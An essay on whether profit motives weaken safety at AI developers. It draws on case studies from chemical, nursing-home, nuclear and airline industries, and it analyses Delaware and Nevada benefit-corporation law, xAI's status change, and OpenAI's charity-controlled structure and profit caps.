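Directors usually also have a personal financial reason to favour profit. Meta required outside directors to own at least $750,000 of its shares and employee directors to own at least $4 million. McRitchie called this a conflict of interest, because it encouraged directors to put Meta's profits ahead of the wider economy. Laster thought it aligned them with the stockholders they were supposed to serve. Both can be right, because decisions that benefit Meta's stockholders may harm everyone else.

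In *New Thinking on "Shareholder Primacy"* (2012), Stout wrote that market forces limit directors' discretion only at the margin. That may be true of a company such as Alphabet, which can fund much of its research from profits, but it is much less true of a developer that has to raise money repeatedly to train new models. The business judgment rule protects such a developer's directors from lawsuits if they decide against a profitable release, but they still have to persuade investors to buy the next issue of shares.

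## What do other dangerous industries show about profit and safety?

If directors are mostly free to spend money on safety, how much they spend will depend largely on what an accident would cost the company. AI developers are too new to provide much evidence, but researchers have used the long records of chemical companies, nursing homes, nuclear plants and airlines to test whether profit makes companies dangerous. Economists disagree. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) cites a 2022 survey in which 47% of leading financial economists said that maximising profit does not create significant negative externalities, and 30% said that it does.

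### A harm that took decades to appear

From 1951 to 2013, the chemical company DuPont used PFOA, or C8, to make the non-stick coating Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. The plant released C8 into the air, the Ohio River and landfills. C8 does not break down in the environment, and it accumulates in human blood. By 1981, DuPont knew that C8 enlarged the livers of rats and could pass from pregnant workers to their babies. The company monitored seven of its workers' babies, and two had birth defects in their eyes and nostrils. DuPont moved women out of the Teflon unit but did not tell the authorities or nearby residents. In 1984, its employees quietly collected local tap water and found C8 in it.

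The heads of DuPont's business units met that May to decide whether to stop using C8, continue with equipment to burn the waste, or continue without the equipment. They understood that the company's medical and legal departments favoured stopping. They chose to continue without the equipment, and DuPont more than doubled its production of C8.

Shapira and Zingales used internal documents released in later lawsuits to calculate whether this was a good decision for shareholders. The incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, or about $19 million in total in 1984 dollars. The pollution did at least $369 million of harm, an estimate that covers only six diseases among the 70,000 people living nearest the plant and excludes environmental damage. The incinerator could have prevented most of this harm, so building it would clearly have been better for society.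 DuPont could also have kept making Teflon, which was worth about $1.1 billion to the company.

DuPont eventually paid more than $1 billion in settlements, fines and medical monitoring, but nearly all of it after 2004. A safe investment in 1984 earned 9.8% a year, so the largest settlement, $670 million in 2017, was worth only about $31 million in 1984. All the payments together were worth about $100 million. Assuming the incinerator would have prevented them, it was a good investment for shareholders only if DuPont had more than a 19% chance of being caught.

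Shapira and Zingales think the chance looked lower than that, because DuPont was found out only through several unlikely events. A farmer whose cattle had died found, through a family connection, a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies. DuPont's lawyers had written frank emails without realising that a court could obtain them. West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people to claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. And the plaintiffs' lawyers used settlement money to pay residents $400 each for blood samples and an interview, which made it possible to link C8 to disease.

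This argument is weaker than it seems, because DuPont was more likely to be caught in some way than in this particular way. Better evidence comes from 1991, when the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offered companies reduced penalties for reporting chemical risks they had withheld. They sent in 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined. So companies had been withholding a great deal from the EPA, mostly without being caught.

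Nobody knows what odds the executives had in mind, or whether they thought about the decision this way at all. The memo on the 1984 meeting recorded a consensus that C8 did not "pose a health hazard at low level chronic exposure", but Shapira and Zingales point out that the memo left out important findings. The executives may have knowingly risked their neighbours' health, or they may have believed the kind of reassuring summary that tends to reach the top of a chain of command.

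The law gave DuPont little reason to learn more. A 1976 statute let companies keep using existing chemicals unless the EPA had evidence of a substantial risk, and most of the evidence was in the companies' own files. In 1991, DuPont's scientists asked for money to study the effects of exposure, and executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". The risk to personal reputations was not much of a deterrent either. When serious press coverage began in 2003, 19 of the 29 people who had been directors in 1984 had died or retired, and the coverage did not name the business executives who had made the decision.

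This evidence comes from one company, which Shapira and Zingales chose because its good reputation and long-term outlook made it an unlikely offender. They report that other researchers have since found statistical support for one part of their account, that companies behave worse when there is no independent local newspaper to report on them.

### When investors press harder

The DuPont case has no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether owners less interested in profit would have bought the incinerator. Nursing homes allow a better test. Private equity firms buy companies with investors' money and a lot of debt, and usually aim to sell them at a profit within a few years. According to NBER's *How Patients Fare When Private Equity Funds Acquire Nursing Homes* (2021), these firms owned less than 1% of US skilled nursing facilities in 2005 and 9% in 2015.

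*Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2024) studied how private equity ownership of nursing homes affected patients covered by Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people. The homes that private equity bought took in patients with lower health risks, so a simple comparison of death rates would have made them look safer than they were. The researchers therefore compared similar patients who lived at different distances from a private equity home, since those who lived closer were more likely to go there for reasons unrelated to their health. They found that private equity ownership raised mortality during the stay and the following 90 days by 11%. From a baseline of 18 deaths per 100 patients, that would be an increase to about 20. Nurse staffing and compliance with care standards fell.

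The result has changed little in revision. The 2021 version, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?*, estimated a 10% increase in mortality, or 20,150 additional deaths over twelve years. But the estimate is valid only if living near a nursing home owned by private equity is unrelated to other causes of death, and it applies only to patients whose choice of home depended on distance.

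The study compared private equity with ordinary for-profit owners, not with charities. This was possible because so many US nursing homes already operate for profit, as Tradeoffs' *Private Equity's Impact on Nursing Home Quality* (2021) explains. The researchers found that strengthening the profit motive did harm in a business where the government pays many of the bills and families struggle to judge the quality of care, having little reason to suspect the owner's staffing budget when a frail patient dies a few weeks early.

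Publicly traded companies are also under pressure to meet analysts' profit forecasts, because missing one can sharply lower their share price. eBay's share price, for example, fell 22% when its profit for the last quarter of 2004 came in one cent a share below the forecast (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix*, 2017). In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) asked whether managers put workers at risk to avoid missing forecasts. They compared companies that met or just beat the forecast, which are the most likely to have strained to reach it, with companies that missed it or beat it comfortably.

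About one worker in 24 was injured at companies that barely met their financial forecasts, compared with one in 27 at other companies, according to OHS Insider's *New Study Finds Efforts to Meet Financial Benchmarks May Undermine Safety*. The researchers' own account, reposted by Metroforensics (2017), covers 868 companies between 2002 and 2011. After controlling for other factors, the researchers found that injury rates were 5% to 15% higher in periods when a company barely met its forecast. Those companies also gave their employees more work and cut spending that managers could easily postpone. The link was stronger where unions were weaker and where a company's insurance premiums rose less after injuries.

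The study can't rule out that something else, such as a sudden rush of orders, both pushed profits up to the forecast and caused more accidents. It also doesn't show that investors' attention is always bad for safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found fewer injuries at companies that more analysts followed, especially where internal governance was weak. Managers at these companies were also more likely to discuss safety when they presented their results. These findings can both be true, because analysts may notice a company's bad safety record, while a forecast just out of reach gives managers a reason to put off maintenance until next quarter. Anthropic and SpaceX are newly listed and now have forecasts to meet.

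### When an accident stops the income

US nuclear power provides the best-known evidence on the other side. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, regulated utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent companies that sold electricity at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in safety at the plants that were sold with changes over the same years at the plants that were not, which cancels out any industry-wide improvement.

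Safety improved at the plants that changed hands. They had fewer unplanned shutdowns, fires and serious enforcement actions, although these events are rare, so the estimates are imprecise. Their workers also received less radiation, and the plants produced more electricity.

Hausman suggests that the new owners ran their plants more carefully because a shutdown cost them so much. A reactor is expensive to build but cheap to run, so almost all the revenue from an extra day of operation is profit. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor sells electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour, each idle day costs its owner about $960,000 in sales. A regulated utility had less to lose, because regulators set its prices to cover its costs. As *Unbundling the Atom* (2019) explains, the profit of a monopoly regulated this way depends on how much capital it has invested, rather than on how well it runs its plants.

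The improvement may be smaller than it first appeared. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods used to study unplanned shutdowns. The effect became much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant when they excluded 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, replied to their criticisms. The evidence that profit made the plants safer is therefore fragile, but neither side found that profit made them more dangerous.

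Hausman also warns that nobody can measure the most important risk, that of a catastrophic accident. The analysis therefore has to assume that this risk rises and falls with the number of small accidents. The argument about lost income also depends on a regulator that can shut down an unsafe plant, since otherwise the owner could keep running it and earning money. There is some separate evidence that regulators matter. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that reactors that had gone through longer reviews before getting an operating licence later reported fewer safety events. This is only a correlation, but it held after controlling for many other factors.

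Hausman adds that an owner who expects to close a plant soon may skip repairs, because there is little future income to protect. Airlines with money problems might do the same. Raghavan and Rhoades (2005), in *Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety*, found that less profitable US airlines had more accidents. But BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* describes earlier research on the question as contradictory, and reports a study by Peter Madsen that may explain why. Madsen found that, among 133 US airlines between 1990 and 2007, accidents were most likely when an airline's profit was close to its target. For each 10% that profit was above or below the target, an accident was 7% less likely.

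This looks much like the pattern in workplace injuries. An airline slightly short of its target may be tempted to delay some maintenance, while one far below the target could not close the gap that way and one far above it has no need to. But accidents are so rare that a handful could change the result. BYU News cites an estimate that someone who took one domestic flight a day could expect to go about 36,000 years without being killed.

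All these airlines were trying to make money, so the research compares their finances rather than their motives. It still shows that companies can be extremely safe while seeking profit. Airlines have strong reasons to be careful, because a crash is impossible to hide, investigators can usually find the cause, and the authorities can ground the fleet. Boeing had most of the same reasons, but they were not enough to prevent the 737 MAX crashes.

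### Chernobyl

The Soviet state owned the Chernobyl nuclear plant, so no shareholder profited from its electricity. On 26 April 1986, its operators were testing whether a turbine could keep the cooling pumps running for a short time after a power cut. The test was about nine hours late because Kiev's grid controllers had needed the reactor's output during the day. The operators let the reactor's power fall much too low, then pulled out most of the control rods, which slow the nuclear reaction, to raise it again. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the rods started to go back in, but their graphite sections briefly sped up the reaction at the bottom of the core, and the reactor exploded.

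Soviet engineers had noticed this flaw in 1983 at a plant in Lithuania. The reactor's designers told other plants they would correct it but had not done so by 1986, and the operators at Chernobyl did not understand how dangerous it was. The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers at first relied on the Soviet account and mainly blamed the operators. In 1992, they shifted much of the blame to the reactor's design and to the way the Soviet nuclear industry treated safety.

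At Chernobyl, as at DuPont, people who knew about a danger did not properly warn those it threatened, and the organisation was under pressure to keep producing. A ministry that sets output targets can create that pressure, just as a stock market can. The authorities remained secretive after the explosion. They took about 36 hours to begin evacuating the nearby city of Pripyat, and they announced the accident only after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation.

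This does not show that states run dangerous technology worse than companies do. The state-controlled utility EDF has operated France's reactors for decades without a comparable disaster. The Soviet Union also lacked some protections that a democracy can have under any kind of ownership, such as the independent courts that West Virginia residents eventually used to force DuPont to hand over its files.

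### Which of these conditions hold for AI?

The industries with better outcomes are those where people can more easily see the harm, connect it to a company and make that company pay. The table gives a rough judgement for each case.

| | Can outsiders see the harm? | Can they trace it to the firm? | Does it appear quickly? | Does it cost the firm much? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont's C8 | Not for decades | Only through lawsuits | No | Little, in 1984 money |
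| Private equity nursing homes | Only in statistics | Rarely, for any one death | Within months | Apparently not enough |
| Workplace injuries | Mostly | Yes | Usually | Partly, through insurance |
| Faults that shut down a US reactor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Airline crashes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Cost is probably the condition that matters most, though five cases are too few to prove it. The other three matter to a profit-seeking company mostly because they determine whether it will have to pay. Workplace injuries also show that companies can still be tempted to take risks when they are close to a target, even if most of the conditions are met.

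Some harms from AI meet all four conditions. If a model deletes a customer's files, she notices at once, knows whose model did it and can switch to a competitor. Developers therefore have much the same reasons to prevent such faults as airlines and reactor owners have.

Crimes committed with the help of a model are harder to trace back to it. A hospital will know within minutes that criminals have locked its computers, but it may never learn which model they used or whether they could have managed without one. The developer may have a record of the conversation and so know more than the victim, as DuPont did. If the criminals ran a copy of a published model on their own machines, the developer will have no record either.

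Slow harms to users' mental health or judgement are most like C8. They may affect many people slightly, and each person would have trouble separating the effect of a flattering chatbot from everything else in her life. Statistical studies could find such harm, as they did in nursing homes, but only if researchers can get data on who used which model and how.

Investigators might well trace an AI catastrophe to a particular developer, but the developer could pay for only a fraction of the damage, and its owners might reasonably judge the accident too unlikely to justify spending much on prevention. Airlines became safe partly by learning from crashes, each of which killed a limited number of people. Nuclear regulators instead count small failures and treat them as warnings. This could work for AI if developers had to report their small failures, and if those failures become more common as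 the risk of a disaster rises.

AI differs from these industries in two ways that affect how far the comparison holds. First, developers release new models every few months, so the harm from a bad release may appear while the executives who approved it are still in their jobs. Penalties would also arrive sooner. At the interest rate used for DuPont, a $1 billion penalty two years away is worth about $830 million today, while one 33 years away is worth only about $46 million. In this respect, the threat of having to pay should restrain AI developers more than it restrained DuPont.

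The other, less encouraging difference is that an AI developer loses a month of income from a finished model for each extra month of testing. A reactor owner who prevents faults gets more days of income, so safety and profit largely go together once the plant is running. For an AI developer, they can still conflict after release, because a model with a dangerous ability can keep earning money until the developer withdraws it, by choice or on a government's orders. Hausman's findings are therefore a better guide to how carefully a developer will keep its service running than to how long it will test a model before release.

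Developers also partly control how visible the danger is, because they decide which dangerous abilities to test for. A test that finds one creates a record that a court might later obtain, so a company worried about lawsuits may prefer not to run the test, just as DuPont preferred not to fund its study. Shapira and Zingales warn that higher penalties can make this worse, because a company with more to lose has more reason to avoid finding out.

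## What does becoming a public benefit corporation change?

Directors of an ordinary company can usually spend money on safety, as long as they can describe it as good for shareholders in the long run. Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) don't need that justification, because the law requires them to balance shareholders' financial interests against other interests. But only shareholders can sue over how directors strike that balance, and they would rarely win.

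People often confuse PBCs with B Corps and benefit corporations. Engadget's *Why OpenAI is trying to untangle its 'bespoke' corporate structure* explains that a B Corp is a company that has completed a self-assessment and pays an annual fee to B Lab, a non-profit, for a stamp of approval with no legal force. B Lab also developed the benefit corporation, a legal form that Maryland was the first state to adopt, in 2010. *A Tall Order* (Brakman Reiser, 2026) treats Delaware's PBC as a separate form. Delaware introduced it in 2013, and Anthropic and OpenAI Group both use it. xAI started as a benefit corporation in Nevada, where the rules are different.

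### What Delaware's law requires

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter (sections 361 to 368 of the state's corporation law) sets the rules for PBCs. Under section 361, the rest of Delaware company law applies to a PBC wherever the subchapter has no rule of its own. Shareholders therefore elect the directors as in any other company, and the directors must still watch for mission-critical dangers.

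Section 362 requires the company to name at least one specific public benefit in its charter. This can be almost any positive effect on people other than shareholders, including a scientific or technological one. Anthropic's is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ...", according to the Future of Life Institute. A stated benefit can also be a reason to hurry. xAI's registered purpose in Nevada was "to advance human scientific discovery and deepen understanding of the universe", and a board with that purpose could argue that releasing a model early would serve both science and the company's shareholders.

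Section 363 now only prevents certain mergers with non-profits, and section 364 requires share certificates to say that the company is a PBC.

The board's main duty, under Section 365, is to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people the company affects and the stated public benefit. The board doesn't have to give the three equal weight, or put safety first. If a release would earn $1 billion but expose hospitals to a small risk of attack, the law doesn't set a maximum acceptable risk. Jensen thought an unranked list of goals like this would leave managers with no way to decide.

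A director satisfies the duty if her decision meets three conditions:

1. She informed herself before deciding.
2. She had no conflict of interest.
3. The decision was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

Owning shares in the company does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest. Directors also owe no duty to the people the company affects or to those its stated benefit is meant to help.

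Even a director who fails this test will probably not owe damages. Delaware lets companies excuse directors from damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under section 365, a failure to balance is not disloyalty or bad faith unless the director had a conflict of interest or the charter says otherwise. Companies originally had to write this rule into their charters, but the Delaware General Assembly's *Chapter 256* made it the default in 2020. A company that wanted to show it was serious could give up this protection by stating in its charter that failing to balance is disloyal.

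Section 366 requires the board to send shareholders a statement at least once every two years. The statement must include the board's objectives for the public benefit and for the people the company affects, the standards it has chosen to measure progress, the facts about that progress, and its own assessment of how well the company has done. The company does not have to publish the statement or use an outside standard unless its charter or bylaws require it.

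Summaries often get this reporting duty wrong. For example, the law firm Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware’s Status* (2020) says that PBCs must report "biannually", which normally means twice a year, but the statute says "biennially", which means every two years. An AI developer could release several generations of models between two statements.

Going public makes it much easier for shareholders to sue over a company's mission. Under section 367, they can sue to enforce the balance only if together they own at least 2% of the company's shares. In a private company worth $500 billion, that would be $10 billion of shares. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, $2 million of shares is enough when that is less than 2%. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, that is about 24,100 shares.

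Under Section 368, these rules don't change the law for other companies. A shareholder of an ordinary company therefore can't argue that its directors have less freedom because they did not choose the PBC form.

### Getting in and out

Delaware has made it much easier to become a PBC and to stop being one. Under the original 2013 law (Delaware General Assembly, *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code*), an ordinary company with shareholders could become a PBC only if holders of 90% of each class of shares agreed. To stop being one, it needed the approval of two-thirds of each class, including shares that normally had no vote. By 2020, either change required two-thirds of the voting shares. An amendment that year removed the special voting requirements, and a majority of the outstanding shares is now enough, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2020).

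In a company with 100 million voting shares, shareholders who wanted to keep the mission once needed about 33.4 million shares to stop the company from giving up its public benefit status. They now need 50 million. The board must also propose the change, so shareholders who want to give up the status may have to replace the directors first. Founders can write a higher threshold into the charter, but the law does not require one.

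### A six-month delay

Suppose a listed Delaware PBC has promised to develop AI safely for the benefit of humanity. It has finished a model that would bring in $1 billion of profit a month, but its testers find that the model sometimes helps people break into hospital networks. The board delays the model's release for six months while engineers fix the problem, which costs shareholders up to $6 billion.

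Shareholders with $2 million of shares could sue, arguing that the board gave their financial interests too little weight. They would probably lose, because the directors read the test results and the revenue forecast, none of them had a stake in a rival, and a sensible person could approve of the delay.

Now suppose the board releases the model immediately. The hospitals and their patients cannot sue over how the board balanced the competing interests, and neither can an employee unless she owns enough shares or joins with others who do. (If criminals use the model to attack a hospital, its patients might sue for negligence, but they could do that whatever the company's legal form.) A shareholder who cares about the patients could sue, but she would probably lose too, because the directors could have read the same test results and concluded that the risk was small and that the model would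 help millions of users.

Either suit would have a better chance if the directors had a conflict of interest or had not informed themselves. For example, a director might have voted for the delay while owning much of a competitor, or the board might have released the model without asking for the test results. But even a strong case against the release might come too late, since criminals could use the model before the court ruled.

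An ordinary company's board would probably win both cases too, because of the business judgment rule. But the PBC's board could safely write in its minutes that shareholders would lose $6 billion, and never recover it, so that hospital patients would be safer. An ordinary company's board that wrote this would risk a ruling like the one against Henry Ford.

### The case for the form

This freedom to be honest could affect the board's decisions as well as its minutes. A safety researcher in an ordinary company may have to argue that an attack on a hospital would damage the brand, but in a PBC she can argue that it would hurt patients, and a manager can't reply that the law forbids the board from considering that. *A Strong First Step* (2026), a defence of PBCs, argues that boards that take the duty seriously will consider all the costs and benefits of a decision, not only its effect on profits.

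PBC status might also help a company protect its mission in a takeover. Under the Revlon rule, an ordinary company's board that had decided to sell could not accept $90 billion from a safer buyer over $100 billion from a rival, but a PBC's board probably could. Dammann, a law professor, told Engadget he was "fairly confident" that the rule does not apply to PBCs, though another law professor, Michael Dorff, pointed out that nobody has tested this in court. PBC status also protects the mission only while the directors want to protect it, and a determined bidder can ask shareholders to elect different directors.

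A third advantage of becoming a PBC is the signal it sends to employees and customers. Dorff and two colleagues suggest that some of them will sacrifice some of their own interests to support a company's social purpose. For an AI developer, the signal might attract a scarce researcher who could earn more elsewhere. But a signal is convincing only if a less committed company would find it hard to copy. Becoming a PBC is easy, and leaving has been easier since 2020.

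### The case against it

In *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (2024, on the legal site Lawfare), McDonnell and Rozenshtein argue that benefit corporations have no strong way to stop profit from taking priority. The form relies on a statement of purpose, directors' duties and disclosure, and they think none of these would do much even to slow a company that uses the public interest as a pretext. They put more hope in changing who chooses the directors, as OpenAI has tried to do with a charity and Anthropic with a trust. They also worry that unusual corporate structures will reassure regulators who ought to be supervising these companies more closely.

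Their criticism applies most strongly to a board that wants to put profit first. If the directors already want to be careful, becoming a PBC removes a legal worry and gives them a better answer to angry shareholders. Even *A Strong First Step* claims only that boards will weigh everything if they take the duty seriously. Shareholders choose PBC boards, so Strine's warning about directors who answer only to shareholders applies to PBCs too.

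In *The "Value" of a Public Benefit Corporation*, the law professors Fisch and Davidoff Solomon ask what the form is still worth now that shareholders can abandon it more easily, and whether its benefits can survive in a publicly traded company. Most of a company's shareholders can change within a few years of a stock market listing, and a majority of the new ones can end the mission if the board agrees.

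### What investors seem to expect

There is little evidence on whether PBCs behave better than other companies, but there is some on who invests in them. *The Future or Fancy?* (Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon, 2021) covers 295 Delaware PBCs that raised more than $2.5 billion in 707 funding rounds between 2013 and 2019. Nine of the ten investors that took part in the most funding by value were conventional profit-seeking firms, such as Google Ventures and SoftBank.

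PBCs raised less money in each round than ordinary start-ups that had attracted the same group of investors, and the gap grew as companies matured:

| Stage | Median round, ordinary start-up | Median round, PBC |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator or incubator | $0.12 million | $0.085 million |
| Seed | $1.82 million | $1.6 million |
| Early venture capital | $7.05 million | $4.52 million |
| Later venture capital | $21 million | $5 million |

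PBCs still had somewhat smaller funding rounds after the researchers controlled for age, stage, industry and year. Investors may have been cautious about an unfamiliar legal form, or PBCs may have had less ambitious plans that the data did not capture.

Profit-seeking funds would have little reason to invest in a public benefit corporation if they expected its directors to give up large profits for the public. Dorff and colleagues offer three explanations for why such funds have invested anyway. A social purpose might pay for itself by attracting customers and staff. The company might be "purpose washing", or advertising a purpose it doesn't intend to follow. Or investors might dislike the form but accept it because promising start-ups are scarce.

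PBCs that sold to consumers raised about $13.7 million each on average, twice as much as other PBCs. This fits the first two explanations, and the data do not distinguish between them. None of the three explanations suggests that investors expected much sacrifice.

The researchers predicted that investment in PBCs would stay mostly in small, new firms for some time. Anthropic's $81.3 billion share offering shows that a PBC can now raise very large sums. But its buyers may have had the same range of motives, so we can't infer from the sale how they would react to an expensive delay.

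Companies have also neglected the reporting duty. Dorff and colleagues cite a 2015 study by J. Haskell Murray in which only 8% of a sample of benefit corporations had produced the report their state's law required. The four states in the sample did not require companies to file the report with the state, and their laws set no express penalty for failing to produce one.

### Do directors use their discretion?

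The law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita doubt that corporate leaders who are given discretion to protect people other than shareholders will use it. Directors and executives have little to gain by spending shareholders' money on others.

*The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020) examines a 2019 statement in which the chief executives of more than 180 large US companies promised to serve customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. It reports a survey that asked the companies whether their boards had approved the decision to sign. Of the 48 that answered, only one said yes. Since boards normally approve major changes of policy, the executives probably did not think they were making one.

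*For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (2021), which they wrote with Kobi Kastiel, covers more than a hundred sales of companies to private equity firms in states whose laws already let directors consider employees and communities when selling. The directors negotiated gains for shareholders, and often for executives and themselves, but very little for anyone else. The few protections they obtained for employees or communities had little practical effect. Private equity buyers usually pay well above the market price, so the directors could have traded a small part of that gain for, say, a promise not to close a factory.

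The finding may not fully apply to AI developers. Those state laws only permit directors to consider people other than shareholders, while a PBC's directors must do so. The companies in the study also had not chosen a public mission, whereas some AI founders chose one at the start and hired people who believed in it. But the PBC duty is so hard to enforce that in practice it works much like permission, and investors apply the same pressure. The study therefore gives us reason to expect little from the legal form alone, and more from directors who would consider other people even without it.

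### Nevada and xAI

Nevada's law is stricter on most points. The table compares Delaware's current rules with the Nevada Revised Statutes' *Benefit Corporations* chapter.

| | Delaware PBC | Nevada benefit corporation |
|---|---|---|
| Required benefit | One or more that the company names | A material positive impact on society and the environment as a whole |
| Report | At least every two years, to shareholders | Every year, to shareholders and on any public website the company has |
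| Outside standard | Optional | Compulsory, but without an audit |
| Who can sue over the benefit | Holders of 2% of the shares, or of $2 million if listed | The company, any director, holders of 2% of a class of shares, owners of 5% of a parent company, and anyone the company's articles name |
| Vote to enter or leave | Majority of shares, unless the charter requires more | Two-thirds of every class |

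The most useful difference may be that a single director of a Nevada public benefit corporation can sue the company, even if she owns no shares. She could do so if the other directors outvoted her on a dangerous release. She could not win money for the company's failure to create a public benefit, though the court might make it pay her legal costs.

Nevada's benefit corporation law gives the public no right to sue. It also doesn't list the state's attorney general among those who can sue a company for drifting from its mission, although the Future of Life Institute stated in 2025 that the attorney general could. xAI could have done its own yearly assessment using a standard that an independent organisation had written, contrary to The Decoder's report that an outsider would have to do the assessment.

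X.AI Corp. was formed on 9 March 2023, according to Nevada's business register (SilverFlume, 2023). Peterson reported in The Information that it was a benefit corporation (*Musk’s xAI Incorporates as Benefit Corporation With ‘Positive Impact’ Goal*). By 9 May 2024, xAI had given up that status. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* cites records filed with Nevada's secretary of state and notes that Musk was in a legal fight with OpenAI at the time.

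A Nevada benefit corporation can give up its status by deleting the statement that it is one from its articles, or through a merger or conversion. Each route requires approval from holders of at least two-thirds of every class of shares, so xAI's shareholders must have approved by that margin if the company followed the law. Nevada's chapter on benefit corporations does not require a company to announce the change, and xAI did not answer questions about why it gave up the status.

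Hardly anyone noticed for about a year that xAI was no longer a public benefit corporation (PBC). Fortune (2025) still described it as a PBC in May 2025, as did the company's lawyers in a lawsuit that month, and the Future of Life Institute listed it as a benefit corporation in July. A customer or employee who chose xAI for its public mission could have kept believing that the company was legally committed to that mission when it no longer was.

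Nevada's two-thirds rule can stop a company from giving up its benefit corporation status only if more than a third of some class of shareholders wants to keep the mission. Under Delaware's default rule, blocking the change would take half of all voting shares.

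## Has control by a charity restrained OpenAI?

OpenAI has tried to protect its mission from shareholders by letting a charity choose the directors. If the arrangement restrains the company, the charity should sometimes have made it give up something its managers or investors wanted. The charity's directors openly defied them once, in November 2023, and had to back down within five days. Its safety committee has also delayed at least two models, but OpenAI has not disclosed which ones or for how long.

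### From donations to capped profits

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit research lab. Its founders included Sam Altman, Elon Musk and the computer scientist Ilya Sutskever, and its early supporters pledged $1 billion in donations, according to Weiss's *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines roughly as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity.

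In March 2019, OpenAI announced that it would need billions of dollars for computing power and staff. It created a subsidiary that could take money from investors, but the charity's board controlled the subsidiary, and the mission legally came before investors' returns. The first investors could get back at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the charity. Microsoft invested soon afterwards, and by 2024 it had reportedly committed more than $13 billion.

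The charity's directors had the legal power to slow the company down, and most of them had no personal stake in its profits because they owned no shares in it.

### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, the board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft announced that he would lead a new AI team there, almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and investors considered writing off their holdings. Five days later, the board reinstated him, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

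*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an independent review attributed the board's attempt to remove the chief executive to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about safety. We therefore can't infer from the episode what would happen if the board blocked a release. But the charity could not replace the chief executive against the wishes of staff and investors, and a board that cannot dismiss its chief executive has little to threaten him with if he ignores it.

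Weiss explains the board's defeat by distinguishing formal control, such as the right to appoint directors, from informal control, which comes from supplying money, computing power or expertise that the company can't do without. He shows that informal control can defeat even directors who care only about the public. In his example, such directors run a start-up with one product and almost no money left. A safety feature would add 10 points to the product's value to society. The start-up's investor threatens to let it close unless the board releases the product immediately, without the feature. If the start-up closes, society gets nothing.

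| Value without the feature | Value with the feature | Board's choice without the threat | Board's choice under the threat | Loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | Release nothing | Release nothing | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Add the feature and release | Let the company close | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Add the feature and release | Release without the feature | 10 |

The threat does the most damage when the product is worth releasing even without the feature. The directors would then rather release a worse product than none, so they can give in without being greedy or insincere.

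OpenAI's board may have been in an even weaker position. If the company had collapsed, many of its staff would probably have continued the same work at Microsoft, which has no charitable mission, so refusing to give in may have led to a worse result than if the work had just stopped. But Weiss's example also assumes that the board believes the threat. An investor who lets a company close loses his own stake, so he might prefer to wait six months for the safety feature. In November 2023 the staff's threat to leave was easy to believe because they could move to Microsoft.

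### What the profit caps did

OpenAI presented the caps partly as a way to make investors and employees balance commercial success with safety. Someone who has reached the cap has less reason to oppose an expensive precaution. Weiss doubts that this works well, partly because some investors profit in other ways. Microsoft could benefit from early access to OpenAI's technology and from selling computing power, and a cap on its financial return limits neither. Weiss cites a survey of 79 corporate venture capital units in which only 11% put financial returns ahead of strategic aims such as these.

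Caps also change how investors feel about risk. Suppose a company is worth $100 million and an investor owns half of it. A safety feature has a 50% chance of raising the company's value to $120 million, by preventing lawsuits, and a 50% chance of lowering it to $90 million, because it costs more than it saves. On average the company gains $5 million, and the public is safer too. Whether the investor supports the feature depends on his cap:

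| Cap on his payout | Payout if the feature loses money | Payout if it makes money | Average | Change from no feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million | None |
| $50 million | $45 million | $50 million | $47.5 million | −$2.5 million |
| $500 million | $45 million | $60 million | $52.5 million | +$2.5 million |

With the middle cap, he bears any loss but gets none of any gain, so he opposes the feature unless he cares enough about the public. With the highest cap, he acts as if he had no cap.

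This result depends on the safety feature being a gamble, whereas many precautions are more like insurance. Suppose instead that the company has an equal chance of being worth $140 million or $60 million, and that a safeguard would make it worth $95 million for certain. An investor with half the shares and no cap would oppose the safeguard, because it would reduce his average payout from $50 million to $47.5 million. If his payout were capped at $50 million, he would support it, because he would get $47.5 million with the safeguard and either $50 million or $30 million without it, an average of $40 million. Caps can therefore make investors more or less careful, depending on the precaution.

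OpenAI's first cap was probably too high to affect most decisions at the time, since few investors expect to make 100 times their money. Later investors reportedly pressed OpenAI to remove the caps, which suggests that they had begun to expect profits large enough for the caps to matter, and that OpenAI removed them just as they were becoming useful.

### How the charity nearly gave up control

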